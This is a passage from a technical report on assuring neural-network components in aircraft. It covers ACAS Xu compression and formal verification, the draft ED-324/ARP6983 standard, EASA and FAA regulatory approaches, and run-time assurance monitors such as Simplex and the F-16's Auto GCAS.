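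That argument depends on the two networks failing independently, just as the case for Watchkeeper's two airspeed probes depended on the probes doing so. Using separate programmers, tools and pictures makes shared errors less likely. But both networks work from a forward-facing camera's view of the same scene, and fog or glare can hide a sign from both. The study reports how closely the two networks' boxes matched, but not how often both were wrong at once, which is the figure needed to support the argument.

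The monitor is also lenient. It accepts two boxes if the area they share is at least 32% of the total area they cover, so two boxes of equal size can be offset by about half their width and still pass. The team chose this limit to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, so it isn't based on how large an error would be dangerous.

Comparing two networks protects well against a sign that only one of them falsely detects, but missed signs are the bigger problem for a system that is supposed to brake. If both networks miss a "do not enter" sign, their outputs match, and a monitor that only compares outputs does not flag an error. If only one misses it, the monitor blocks the correct warning from the other, although it does signal to the rest of the system that the output is invalid.

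Regulators may not accept the step from C to D either. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's position in 2025 was that the assurance level can't be reduced simply because a learned component is part of a larger system. A developer could answer that the two dissimilar networks and the monitor justify the reduction. Bezzecchi and colleagues don't say whether EASA would accept that answer.

The 2023 study leaves the fully autonomous version, which would need level B or A, to future work, and EASA said it would at first accept no learned components at those levels. For UAVs, level C may be enough at SAIL IV, but functions whose failure would be catastrophic need level B at SAIL V and VI. Even if a regulator accepted the whole two-network argument, the argument would not cover a learned function that could bring down a UAV over people at SAIL V or VI.

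## ACAS Xu: one collision-avoidance function as a table and as a network

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for UAVs, has a conventional version to compare with the learned one, which the sign classifier lacked. Its designers calculated its advice in advance and stored it in a large table, and researchers later trained neural networks to reproduce the table. Because both versions do the same job, comparing them separates the effects of learning from the difficulty of the job.

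ACAS Xu belongs to the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X family, which also includes a version for airliners. NASA's Ikhana UAV flew with ACAS Xu in 2014.

### How the table is computed and read

Once a second, the system issues one of five horizontal advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong turn to the left or right (3 degrees per second). The choice depends on the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), its relative heading, both speeds, the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

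Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain where the table comes from. The designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the present state and the chosen advisory determine how likely each next state is. They give a collision a large cost and disruptive alerts smaller ones. A computer then works backwards from the end of the encounter:

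Q(s, a) = cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected cost of advisory a in state s. The sum weights each possible next state s′ by its probability P and assumes the best advisory a′ from then on. Suppose a collision has a cost of 1,000 and a turn has a cost of 1. If the probability of collision is 2% when flying straight and 0.1% when turning, the expected cost is 20 for flying straight and 2 for turning, so the system advises a turn.

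In flight, the software finds the grid point nearest to the measured state and picks the advisory with the best score. When the sensor readings are uncertain, it looks up several likely states and adds their scores, weighted by probability. When there are several intruders, it combines the scores for each intruder.

Nobody could read the whole table, but an engineer who doubts an entry can recalculate it from the model and the costs. Each entry therefore has a traceable reason, which a network's weights lack.

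### Why researchers compressed it

The full calculation produces hundreds of gigabytes of data. The designers reduced this by a factor of 180, mostly by removing grid points where the scores change smoothly. That left 120 million points with five scores each, which take up over 2 gigabytes. Julian and colleagues estimate that the data would have to be under 120 megabytes to fit on older certified avionics, and certifying new computer hardware is slow and expensive.

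Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes still gave a different advisory from the table in over 6% of states. A neural network with about 600,000 parameters needed only 2.4 megabytes and differed from the table in 2% of states. But it took 50 times as long as a table lookup, so 45 small networks replaced it, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Together they take up about as much memory as the large network, and they run slightly faster than the table.

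The two best advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a small error can swap them. Julian and colleagues therefore put a heavier training penalty on errors that pushed the scores towards a swap. In the large network, this raised agreement on turning advisories from 72–74% to 90–94%.

The first set of small networks had about 25% more near mid-air collisions in simulation than the table. After two changes to the training, the final set had slightly fewer than the table, at 1.451 per 10,000 encounters compared with 1.472. If each of the ten million simulated encounters counts equally, that is a difference of 21 collisions in almost 1,500, which could easily be due to chance. Julian and colleagues show some encounters that the networks handled better, and explain that a network's output varies smoothly between grid points, where the table's jumps.

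### What Reluplex proved

Simulation tests only a sample of encounters, so it can miss a bad one. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) instead set out to prove statements about every input in a region. They used 45 prototype networks, each with six layers of 50 units and, by a simple count, 13,305 parameters. Each unit is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its total if positive and zero otherwise.

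One of their ten properties, number 3, concerns an intruder approaching head-on. It covers every state in which all of these are true:

- The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead.
- Its heading is within 2.4 degrees of directly opposite.
- The UAV is flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

In none of these states may the network advise "clear of conflict". The ten results were as follows, with times added up over all the networks tested:

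| | Requirement | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a threshold | Held on 41 networks, no answer on 4 | 110 |
| 2 | Same encounter: "clear" is never the worst choice | Held on 1, failed on 35 | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear" | Held on 42 | 8 |
| 4 | Slower intruder close ahead, moving away: never "clear" | Held on 42 | 3 |
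| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | Held on 1 | 5 |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear" | Held on 1 | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | No answer on 1 | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after a weak left: "clear" or weak left | Failed on 1 | 11 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left | Held on 1 | 28 |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear" | Held on 1 | 6 |

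Katz and colleagues later judged the failures on property 2 acceptable, because the networks have a strong tendency to repeat the previous advisory. The property was stricter than the designers wanted. The failure on property 8 was a real error, an input for which the network's output differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network. Retraining can change every weight, so any earlier proof about that network would have to be run again.

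Property 3 is also weaker than it sounds. The aircraft are closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn moves the UAV only about 20 feet sideways in that time, and passing within 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. If the two aircraft are at the same height, it is too late for any advisory to help. The proof rules out one absurd answer, but it is little evidence that the system avoids collisions.

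### Why the cost grows

A ReLU unit is on when its total is positive and off otherwise. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations, which a computer can check quickly. Verification is difficult because the states depend on the input.

A tiny network, adapted from an example by Katz and colleagues, shows the procedure. It has one input x and two units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and its output is their sum. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the solver has to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Each unit can reach 1, so bounding them separately only shows that the output is at most 2. The solver therefore splits the problem into two cases. If the first unit is on, x is at least 0, the second unit gives zero, and the output is x, which is at most 1. If the first unit is off, x is at most 0 and the output is −x, which is also at most 1.

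A network with n units can have 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 units of one ACAS Xu network. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids such growth in the worst case.

In practice a solver can skip most of the splits. In the tiny network, splitting on one unit also determined the other's state. Reluplex calculates limits on each unit's total and drops any state the limits rule out. It also lets a unit's input and output be inconsistent at first and tries to repair them, splitting on that unit only after five repairs. Splitting on about a tenth of the units often determined the states of the rest. Even so, property 1 took 1.5 million splits.

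Larger input regions take longer to verify because fewer units stay in one state across the whole region. For one test point, Katz and colleagues proved in six seconds that the advisory stayed the same when each input changed by up to 0.01. For changes of up to 0.1, the proof took four hours.

### Collisions over a whole encounter

Each of the ten properties concerns a single advisory, but whether the aircraft collide depends on a minute or more of advisories, each changing the geometry for the next. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks together with the aircraft's motion. They assumed easy conditions, with perfect sensors, instant turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

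Their method works backwards from collisions. They divide all the collision states into about 1.27 million cells and, for each cell, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. They round those earlier states to a grid, run the networks on each, and keep only the states from which the networks would have issued the advisory that leads to the collision. They then repeat the process, going back one second at a time. If every backward path ends before reaching a state where the intruder was still out of range, the rounded system is safe. If a path does reach such a state, they replay the encounter on the original networks without rounding.

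The search usually found a real collision within a minute. In one, the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second while the UAV flies at 114. Based on the published trace, they would pass about 4,250 feet apart if neither turned. Instead, the networks output a right turn for 54 seconds. By the end, the UAV has turned almost 90 degrees and the aircraft are 254 feet apart.

That intruder is flying at nearly the speed of sound, but another collision involves one at 390 feet per second (about 230 knots), an ordinary speed for a small airliner. Seconds before this collision, the advisory jumps from weak left to strong right. At that moment the direction to the intruder passes directly behind the UAV, and the number that represents it jumps from −180 degrees to +180, although the physical direction has barely changed. Bak and Tran consider this jump in the network's input the likely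 cause.

The safety proof covers only part of the speed range. It took 32 minutes and showed that the rounded system has no collisions when the UAV flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. A collision was found again between 950 and 1,000 feet per second. The proof applies only if the aircraft rounds its inputs in the same way, which would make the network behave like a large lookup table.

Random simulation would have missed much of this. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters at constant height, and none of the resulting collisions involved a UAV faster than 452 feet per second. Their method found a collision at 882 feet per second.

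The study is strong evidence that proofs about single advisories are not enough, but it doesn't show how much of the danger comes from learning. Bak and Tran don't report running the same encounters on the table. In one of their collisions, the turn began as soon as the intruder came within range, so using a table with the same range might not have started the turn any earlier.

### Rounding errors and newer verifiers

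The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, as Safeguard's geofence proofs do. A computer using 32-bit floating-point numbers calculates 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 as 0 if it adds first and as 1 if it subtracts first. A network adds up thousands of products, and different chips and software libraries may add them in different orders.

When two advisories have almost equal scores, the difference could change a left turn into a right turn. A single swap may do little harm, since the model gives both turns similar scores, but repeated swaps could delay the UAV's turn.

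The verifier also makes rounding errors. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. It checked the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations when the error was too large. Katz and colleagues state that this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee them. Bak and Tran note that rounding errors can cause later verifiers to give wrong proofs too, whereas their own method only has to run the networks.

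One remedy is for the solver to output a proof that a separate program can check. The checker is much smaller and simpler than the solver, so it is easier to assure. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) cut the average size of such proofs for ACAS Xu by over 80%, which also made them faster to check. But it also reports an ACAS Xu case in which the solver itself seemed to be numerically unstable.

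Verifiers have become much faster since 2017. An annual competition includes 186 ACAS Xu problems based on the ten properties. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), these problems originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows each tool 116 seconds per problem. The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, uses graphics processors to calculate bounds on many units at once, and splits the problem into smaller ones when the bounds are too loose.

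Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke a property only within a small tolerance. One tool could then prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it breaks the property with no tolerance when run on one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases could still give different results on another system. An aircraft manufacturer would therefore need evidence for the computer it intends to fly.

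Some researchers have moved from yes-or-no answers to probabilities. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower limits on how often a network breaks property 2. That could be more useful than knowing that most of the networks break it somewhere, provided that the assumed mix of encounters is realistic. However, the study changes the property's meaning when restating it. It describes property 2 as forbidding "clear" as the best choice, while Katz and colleagues forbade it as the worst. The intruder in this property is far away and slow, so "clear" ought to be the best choice.

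### Keeping part of the table

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) proposes a hybrid that removes the need to prove the networks right everywhere. It uses them only in regions where a check before flight has shown that they agree with the table, and uses a stored part of the table elsewhere. A follow-up, *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022), uses ACAS Xu to work out how an applicant might argue that such a system meets the coming standard for learned components.

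The hybrid makes the weights much less important to the safety argument, because nobody has to explain a weight if the network's advisory matches the table's throughout a region. But storing part of the table uses some of the memory that the networks saved. Pagetti (2023), in slides on this work, gives the original reduction as 4 gigabytes to 3 megabytes. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, put the hybrid at 65 megabytes or more for each of five tables, one per previous advisory. That is at least 325 megabytes in total, far below the 4.7 gigabytes of their full tables but well above the 120 megabytes that Julian and colleagues were aiming for.

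Boniol and colleagues also measured how closely five of the networks match the tables. The networks gave the same advisory as the table in 92–99% of the states where the table's advisory is "clear", but in only 57–70% of those where it is a turn. An average over all states hides this gap because most states are "clear". The low figures may overstate the effect of learning, though, because the networks may have been trained on a different version of the tables. Boniol's tables have about 450 million states in total, while Julian and colleagues describe 120 million.

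Boniol and colleagues' own alternative, a set of five binary decision diagrams, involves no learning. A binary decision diagram reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests on the input's bits, and stores identical branches only once. Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so large parts of the table can share branches. The five diagrams total about 12 megabytes and give exactly the table's advisory at every grid point. Boniol and colleagues checked the generated code against every table entry, which is possible because the number of entries is finite.

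If that result holds up, the original reason for using a network is much weaker. However, the diagrams store only the chosen advisory and not the scores. This is a serious limitation, because ACAS Xu needs the scores to handle several intruders at once and to weigh several likely states when its sensors are uncertain. Storing the scores would make the diagrams much larger.

### Does an exact reference solve the problem?

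A tester can look up the expected answer for any input in the table, without asking a person or trusting a simulator. The lack of such a reference is the sign classifier's worst problem. Engineers can count the network's disagreements with the table, find where they cluster, and decide in advance how to handle them, as in the hybrid.

They still have to decide whether the table is right. Julian and colleagues found that their original table often marked an encounter as over too early and then had to alert again, so its designers corrected it. A network that copied the first version perfectly would have had the same fault. Watchkeeper's averaging rule posed the same difficulty, because code can correctly implement a bad requirement.

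It is also unclear whether the table or the network should take precedence when they disagree between grid points. The table uses the nearest grid point, so its advice can change abruptly halfway between two points. A network that smooths out this step is wrong if the requirement is to match the table. If the requirement is to avoid collisions, the network may be better, but then the table can't be used to judge whether the network is correct.

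Checking written properties doesn't settle the matter either. Boniol and colleagues ran the ten properties on the tables and reported that several fail there, although Katz and colleagues had proved them for networks. This overstates the conflict, because properties 5 to 10 were each written for one previous advisory, and the tables pass all six when each is checked for its own advisory. The failures on properties 5 and 7 occur only after other advisories. Properties 1 and 2 concern scores, which the diagrams don't store, so the versions checked on the tables can't have been quite the same as those proved for the networks.

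Property 5 requires a strong right turn when an intruder is close and approaching from the left. The table sometimes fails this property after a weak right advisory. Either the table is wrong there or the property is too simple for that case, and someone who understands the encounter has to decide which.

An exact reference exists mainly where engineers already have a method that works. This is true of the Collins altitude network, Goodloe's fuel-management example, and any calculation that is accurate but too slow to run on board. In these cases learning saves memory or time, and the designer can weigh that saving against the work of producing the extra evidence. A network would save nothing for the bank limiter or a geofence, because the programmed version is already tiny. Perception has no such reference, although it is where developers have the strongest reason to use a network.

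## The standard being written for learned components

The joint committee that described the gaps in DO-178C is now writing a standard to fill them. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE International calls it ARP6983. It adds a layer between ARP4754B, which covers the whole system, and DO-178C and DO-254, which cover software and electronics. Those three standards stay as they are.

As of 4 December 2026, EUROCAE and SAE International had not announced publication of the standard for learned components. Outsiders know it only from drafts, so its details may still change.

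### What the first issue covers

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, describes the standard's scope as of the seventh draft. The standard applies to aircraft with or without a pilot on board and to ground-based air traffic systems. It covers only components that are trained by supervised learning, in which the algorithm learns from inputs paired with the right answers, and that engineers freeze before use.

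The first issue would cover the runway-sign classifier, because people or a script labelled its pictures, and the ACAS Xu networks, whose right answers came from the table. It would not cover a flight controller trained by trial and error in a simulator. This is reinforcement learning, which uses rewards instead of right answers, and the committee plans to cover it in a second issue. The first issue also excludes unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, and any component that keeps learning in flight. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, still says that AI has "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", which poorly describes the frozen networks that the first issue covers.

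An applicant must do the functional hazard assessment first, and can't use the standard if the assessment requires a level stricter than C. Under EASA's table for UAVs, this excludes functions whose failure would be catastrophic at SAIL V and VI. The standard's first issue also leaves out information security and human factors, which the committee will cover in separate reports. Security matters here because someone who tampers with the training images can change how a network behaves without touching its code.

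Engineers assure the "machine learning constituent" as a unit, meaning one or more trained models together with the data processing they need to run. For the sign classifier, this would include any code that shrinks the camera image before it reaches the network. A network trained on images shrunk one way may do worse on images shrunk another way, and reviewers who checked the network and the shrinking code separately could miss the mismatch.

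According to the slides, a deployed model is software that is either correct or incorrect, yet safety in machine learning depends on performance thresholds and accepted errors. So a classifier that misses 3% of signs is correct if its requirement allows 5%. Much of the safety argument therefore depends on the permitted error rate, which has to come from an analysis of what the aircraft can tolerate. Arbitrary figures like the Munich team's would undermine a real application.

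### From a V to a W

Engineers usually draw aircraft development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements through design to code, then up the right side, testing each level against what they wrote on the way down. This doesn't suit a neural network, because its detailed design comes from training rather than from an engineer.

In March 2020, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software with neural networks, proposed a W instead. Engineers go down into data and training and come back up to verify the trained model. They then go down again to turn the model into something the aircraft's computer can run, and come up a second time to verify that. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, set out the steps, shown here with the sign classifier as an example:

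| Step | What engineers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements management | Write what the system and the component must do | Find over 95% of signs in clear weather |
| Data management | Collect, label and divide the data to suit the requirements | Photograph signs at every required distance |
| Learning process management | Choose the network designs to try and how to compare them | Decide what counts as a correct detection |
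| Model training | Train the candidates and pick the best | Compare them on the validation pictures |
| Learning process verification | Test the chosen model on data held back for the purpose | Study the signs it misses |
| Model implementation | Convert the model for the aircraft's computer | Shorten the numbers that store the weights |
| Inference model verification and integration | Check speed, memory and accuracy on that computer | Confirm an answer within 100 milliseconds |
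| Independent data and learning verification | Check that the data was complete and that the team used it properly | Confirm that no test picture was used in training |
| Requirements verification | Test the system against its original requirements | Taxi past real signs |

ARP4754A already covered the first and last rows, and the rows between them are the addition.

Cima and colleagues also say that engineers may not use the test data while they are still choosing a model, correcting a passage in the 2020 report that could suggest otherwise. A team that tests several models on the same data has to control that reuse carefully, or it can no longer support its claim about performance on new inputs. By that rule, the retrained sign classifier would need fresh test pictures.

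Bezzecchi and colleagues describe ED-324 as following a similar W. Its requirements step must define where and when the component will work, known as its operational design domain. Without a written domain, nobody can say whether the data is complete. With one, engineers can also see how much data is missing. For example, a domain with four airports, four kinds of weather, five times of day and three ranges of distance has 240 combinations. The 500 pictures the Munich team kept would average about two per combination.

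The W adds records of the data and training behind each version of a network, but engineers still can't trace the weights to requirements.

### Checking the installed network against the trained one

Developers often shorten a network's weights from 32 bits to 8 so that the network fits on a small computer. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, 8 bits allow steps of about 1/127, so rounding changes each weight by up to 0.004. In a unit that computes a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, each equal to 0.5, the rounding errors mostly cancel, and the total is typically off by about 0.04. If the errors all had the same sign, the total could be off by nearly 2.

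The draft therefore requires evidence that the installed model still performs like the trained one. Bezzecchi and colleagues say engineers can get this evidence only by running the pieces of software or hardware together. The rest of the implementation follows DO-178C or DO-254 as usual.

This is one of the easier demands to meet, because two versions of a network can be compared without knowing the right answers. If the trained version is wrong on a fraction r of inputs, and the installed version differs from it on a fraction d, the installed version is wrong on at most r + d. For example, if a trained classifier is wrong 3% of the time and the installed version differs from it at most 1% of the time, the installed version is wrong at most 4% of the time. By the 3/N rule, agreement on 300 unlabeled pictures supports the 1% figure with 95% confidence, provided the pictures are a fair sample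 of what the camera will see.

### Seven years of drafting

The committee began work in 2019. By August 2023 it had limited the standard's first issue to supervised learning done before flight, according to *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates* (Pai, 2023), a post to a mailing list of safety engineers. SAE Update (2024) reported in February that the committee was preparing the draft for a ballot.

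That ballot closed on 7 April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited comments from anyone between 1 August and mid-September. EUROCAE had earlier aimed to publish at the end of 2025, but by the consultation the plan was a second ballot in March 2026 and publication in June.

ED-324 had not been published by the end of June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which came out that month, still listed it among the standards under development. On 27 October 2026, a EUROCAE page listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The same page gives 30 June 2027 for the supporting information and worked use cases, so the first applicants may have to interpret the standard without them.

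### EASA's proposed rules

EASA is writing the rules that ED-324 would support. It published notice of proposed amendment 2025-07 on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA presents the notice as its response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. In the notice, EASA turns those general requirements into detailed specifications for "AI trustworthiness", starting with the aviation domains that Article 108 of the Act identifies.

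EASA classifies AI systems by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work in a team with a person, and Level 3 systems are advanced automation. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the notice covers only Levels 1 and 2. It therefore doesn't cover a UAV whose learned component flies it without human supervision. The notice does cover unsupervised learning, which the first issue of ED-324 excludes, so a developer using it could be subject to the rules and have no standard to follow.

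These rules are not yet in force either. EASA plans a second proposal that applies the general specifications to each domain. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that EASA had neither published this proposal nor responded to comments on the first notice, whose comment period closed in March. He also describes a concept paper from June 2026 that extends EASA's guidance to reinforcement learning and Level 3. EASA uses such papers to tell early applicants what it expects, but they are not law.

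Until the rules are final, EASA handles applications one at a time through special conditions based on its concept papers. Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that several companies had applied, and that they expected the first approvals by the end of that year.

### The FAA's roadmap and its objection

The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in August 2024, after two years of meetings with industry. It contains principles but no detailed rules. In Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary, applicants should use existing methods unless these are clearly inadequate, start with functions of low criticality, and keep responsibility with the designers instead of treating the AI as a person. The FAA also wants to gain experience where less is at stake, and names UAVs as an example.

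The FAA settles new questions through issue papers, which record what it and an applicant have agreed for a particular case. It approved the Collins cruising-altitude network this way. Like EASA, it allowed no relief from the assurance level for a network that is a small part of a larger system.

The FAA has helped write ED-324, but it objects that the draft focuses more on the development process than on the finished network. It would rather have applicants set requirements for measurable properties of the installed system and show that the system meets them. These properties include the expected error, the statistical confidence in that figure, how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and whether the data covers all valid inputs.

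This objection has merit, since a team can keep perfect records of its data and training and still end up with a poor network. But measurements of the finished network also depend on the process. An error rate of 1% on pictures without snow doesn't show how the network performs in snow, and only the data records would reveal that snow was missing. Since the draft also sets performance requirements, the disagreement seems to be about emphasis, though an applicant may still have to prepare two sets of evidence.

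### Should the standard or the applications come first?

Bezzecchi and colleagues call the European approach "standards first" and the American one "applications first". The difference is which comes first, since EASA already handles individual applications and the FAA says it will rely on industry standards once they exist.

Knowing the rules in advance matters more for a learned component than for ordinary software. A programmer can add a missing trace link after writing the code, but a company that finds out after training that it should have recorded the weather in every picture may have to collect the pictures again. A shared standard would also let manufacturers use the same evidence for both regulators. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that duplicate certification could make learned components too expensive to develop. All three work for manufacturers that would pay for it, but the concern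 is reasonable.

The argument for starting with applications is that nobody yet knows which evidence best predicts safe behaviour in service. A committee that writes detailed objectives too early may require everyone to produce documents of little value. EASA accepts part of this argument and has said it will recognise ED-324 only if the text reflects experience from many different uses. The FAA's method has also produced an approval, while the standard remains unpublished after seven years.

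Applicants begin with their easiest cases, however, so even many more approvals like the Collins one would not show how to judge a network that detects people under a descending UAV. UAVs could provide more relevant experience, as the FAA hopes, but only if operators record how often the learned component is wrong as well as how often the aircraft crashes.

Neither approach provides a method for levels A and B. The committee has not agreed on guidance for them, and EASA has said it will not accept such applications at first. Service history is not a practical substitute, because it would take as many flight hours as for the bank limiter. A network also has no useful traceability or coverage to rely on instead.

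### Overarching Properties

One FAA-funded study has tried to build an argument for level A. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, do without a fixed list of objectives and ask whether the product has three Overarching Properties. The FAA and NASA are considering these as the basis for another means of compliance. NASA's Michael Holloway, who had found that many DO-178C objectives lacked a recorded reason, wrote the definitions they use. In plain terms, they are:

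- **Intent:** the requirements correctly and completely describe what people want the product to do.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the requirements say, in all foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the requirements don't call for has no unacceptable effect.

Watchkeeper's averaging rule would have failed the intent property, because the code appears to have met a requirement that was wrong. The line of code left in the bank limiter from test flights would have failed the innocuity property. An applicant argues for each property from stated premises and may support a premise with any suitable evidence.

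The study's example is a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway centre line after touchdown. It has cameras on the nose and both wings. Each camera feeds its own unit, in which a filter rejects unusual images and a small network estimates the aircraft's heading and distance from the centre line. A conventional flight management computer compares the three results and sends commands to the autopilot.

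Innocuity is the hardest property to show, because nobody can point to a part of a network and say which requirement it serves. Paul and colleagues get around this by arguing about effects instead of parts:

1. A safety assessment identifies every way in which the network unit could contribute to an unacceptable effect. A wrong answer to a perfectly normal image counts, even though engineers expect some wrong answers from any network.
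2. For each of these, there is a requirement that deals with it, either on the unit or on the equipment that receives its output.
3. Suppose some unneeded part of the network could still cause an unacceptable effect. By step 1 the assessment has identified that effect, and by step 2 a requirement deals with it, which contradicts the supposition. So no part of the network can cause one.

Suppose the right-hand unit receives an ordinary image unlike any in its training data and misestimates the aircraft's position by several metres. The filter lets the image through, and the unit has no other information to detect the mistake. The requirement therefore has to apply to the flight management computer, which must announce a failure when all three inputs disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

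The logic is valid, but the premises are very hard to establish. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove an assessment has found every failure condition, and they list only a few representative ones. Watchkeeper's designers also had a hazard assessment, which rated two blocked probes as highly improbable.

The example requirement has its own gaps. If two units make the same mistake, the inputs don't all disagree and the computer announces nothing. That could easily happen at night, when the network's error score was four to six times as high as in the other conditions tested. The training images also came from a simulated camera on the right wing, so the other two positions would need their own data.

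The delay matters too, and the study doesn't give the length of a cycle. An aircraft rolling at 30 metres per second and pointing 3 degrees off the centre line moves about 1.6 metres sideways every second. Over ten cycles it would drift 1.6 metres at ten cycles per second, but 16 metres at one per second, the rate at which the training images were taken. The study also covers aircraft with no human supervision, on which an announcement does nothing unless another requirement specifies how the aircraft should respond.

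Paul and colleagues present the redundancy as a simple illustration, and the study is not FAA policy. They outline an argument and leave the evidence to whoever builds a real system. The questions they leave open include how to estimate a network's probability of failure, how to test whether a data set is representative, and how to detect a network's mistakes in flight. In their example, the flight management computer protects against a wrong answer, and engineers could program and assure that computer under DO-178C.

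## Bounding a learned component with an assured monitor

The runway alignment study relies on a conventional computer to catch its networks' wrong answers. Run-time assurance generalizes this arrangement. Engineers accept that they can't fully assure the learned component, and concentrate on assuring a simpler monitor that can take over from it.

ASTM International first approved a standard for this method in 2017, while the standard for learned components is still a draft. The second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior*, came out in 2021, and engineers usually refer to it by its number, F3269-21.

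### One unassured function and four assured ones

ASTM uses the term "complex function" for the part that nobody has assured. It can be a neural network, a commercial autopilot whose source code the applicant can't inspect, or electronics from the car industry. A human pilot can fill the role too. Four assured parts surround it:

- The input manager checks incoming data and passes on only what the other assured parts can rely on.
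- The safety monitor compares the behaviour of the aircraft, or of the complex function, with set limits.
- The recovery function produces commands that keep the aircraft safe, for example by levelling the wings or landing.
- The switch connects either the complex function or a recovery function to the aircraft, as the monitor directs.

```
            +--> complex function ------------+
            |                                 v
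sensors ----+                              switch --> aircraft
            |                                ^  ^
            +--> input manager --> monitor --+  |
                       |                        |
                       +--> recovery function --+
```

The designer sets two limits. The aircraft must never cross the outer limit, and crossing it counts as a failure of the whole arrangement, whatever the complex function did. The monitor acts when the aircraft reaches the inner limit. This protects the aircraft only in conditions where the monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can deal with it.

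The safety assessment determines the assurance level of the four parts. The approach appeals to developers partly because they can keep improving the complex function after certification with less rework.

The bank limiter could bound a network much as it bounds a route planner, because it needs only the airspeed and the demanded bank angle. It trims an unsafe command instead of switching to another source. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, count both trimming and switching as run-time assurance.

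### From Simplex to the F-16

The switching design goes back to Simplex, an architecture that Lui Sha, Ragunathan Rajkumar and Michael Gagliardi of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute described in 1995. They wanted industrial control systems that engineers could keep improving without losing dependability. In 1998 Sha and others applied the idea to upgrading a controller in a running system. A proven controller stands by and takes over if the new one drives the system towards a dangerous state.

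The best-known example in aviation is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which has protected human pilots in the US Air Force's F-16 fighters since autumn 2014. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take in a fixed recovery manoeuvre, which rolls the wings level and pulls up, and compares that path with a terrain map. If the path, with a safety buffer, meets the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre.

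Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016. His aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The recovery didn't depend on why the aircraft was diving, and a monitor for a neural network likewise doesn't depend on why the network produced a command. However, the hazard in this case was the ground, which is stationary and already mapped.

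### When the monitor has to act

An aircraft can be inside its limits and already beyond rescue. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit the wall, but no driver or computer can stop it in time. The monitor must therefore act while the recovery can still succeed. For a vehicle that can brake to a halt, the threshold has to lie at least this far from the limit:

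d = e + v·t + v²/(2a)

Here e is the position error, v the speed towards the limit, t the total delay and a the braking deceleration. ASTM's 2017 edition divided the delay into the time to process sensor data, the time for the monitor and switch to decide, and the time for the recovery function to begin its manoeuvre.

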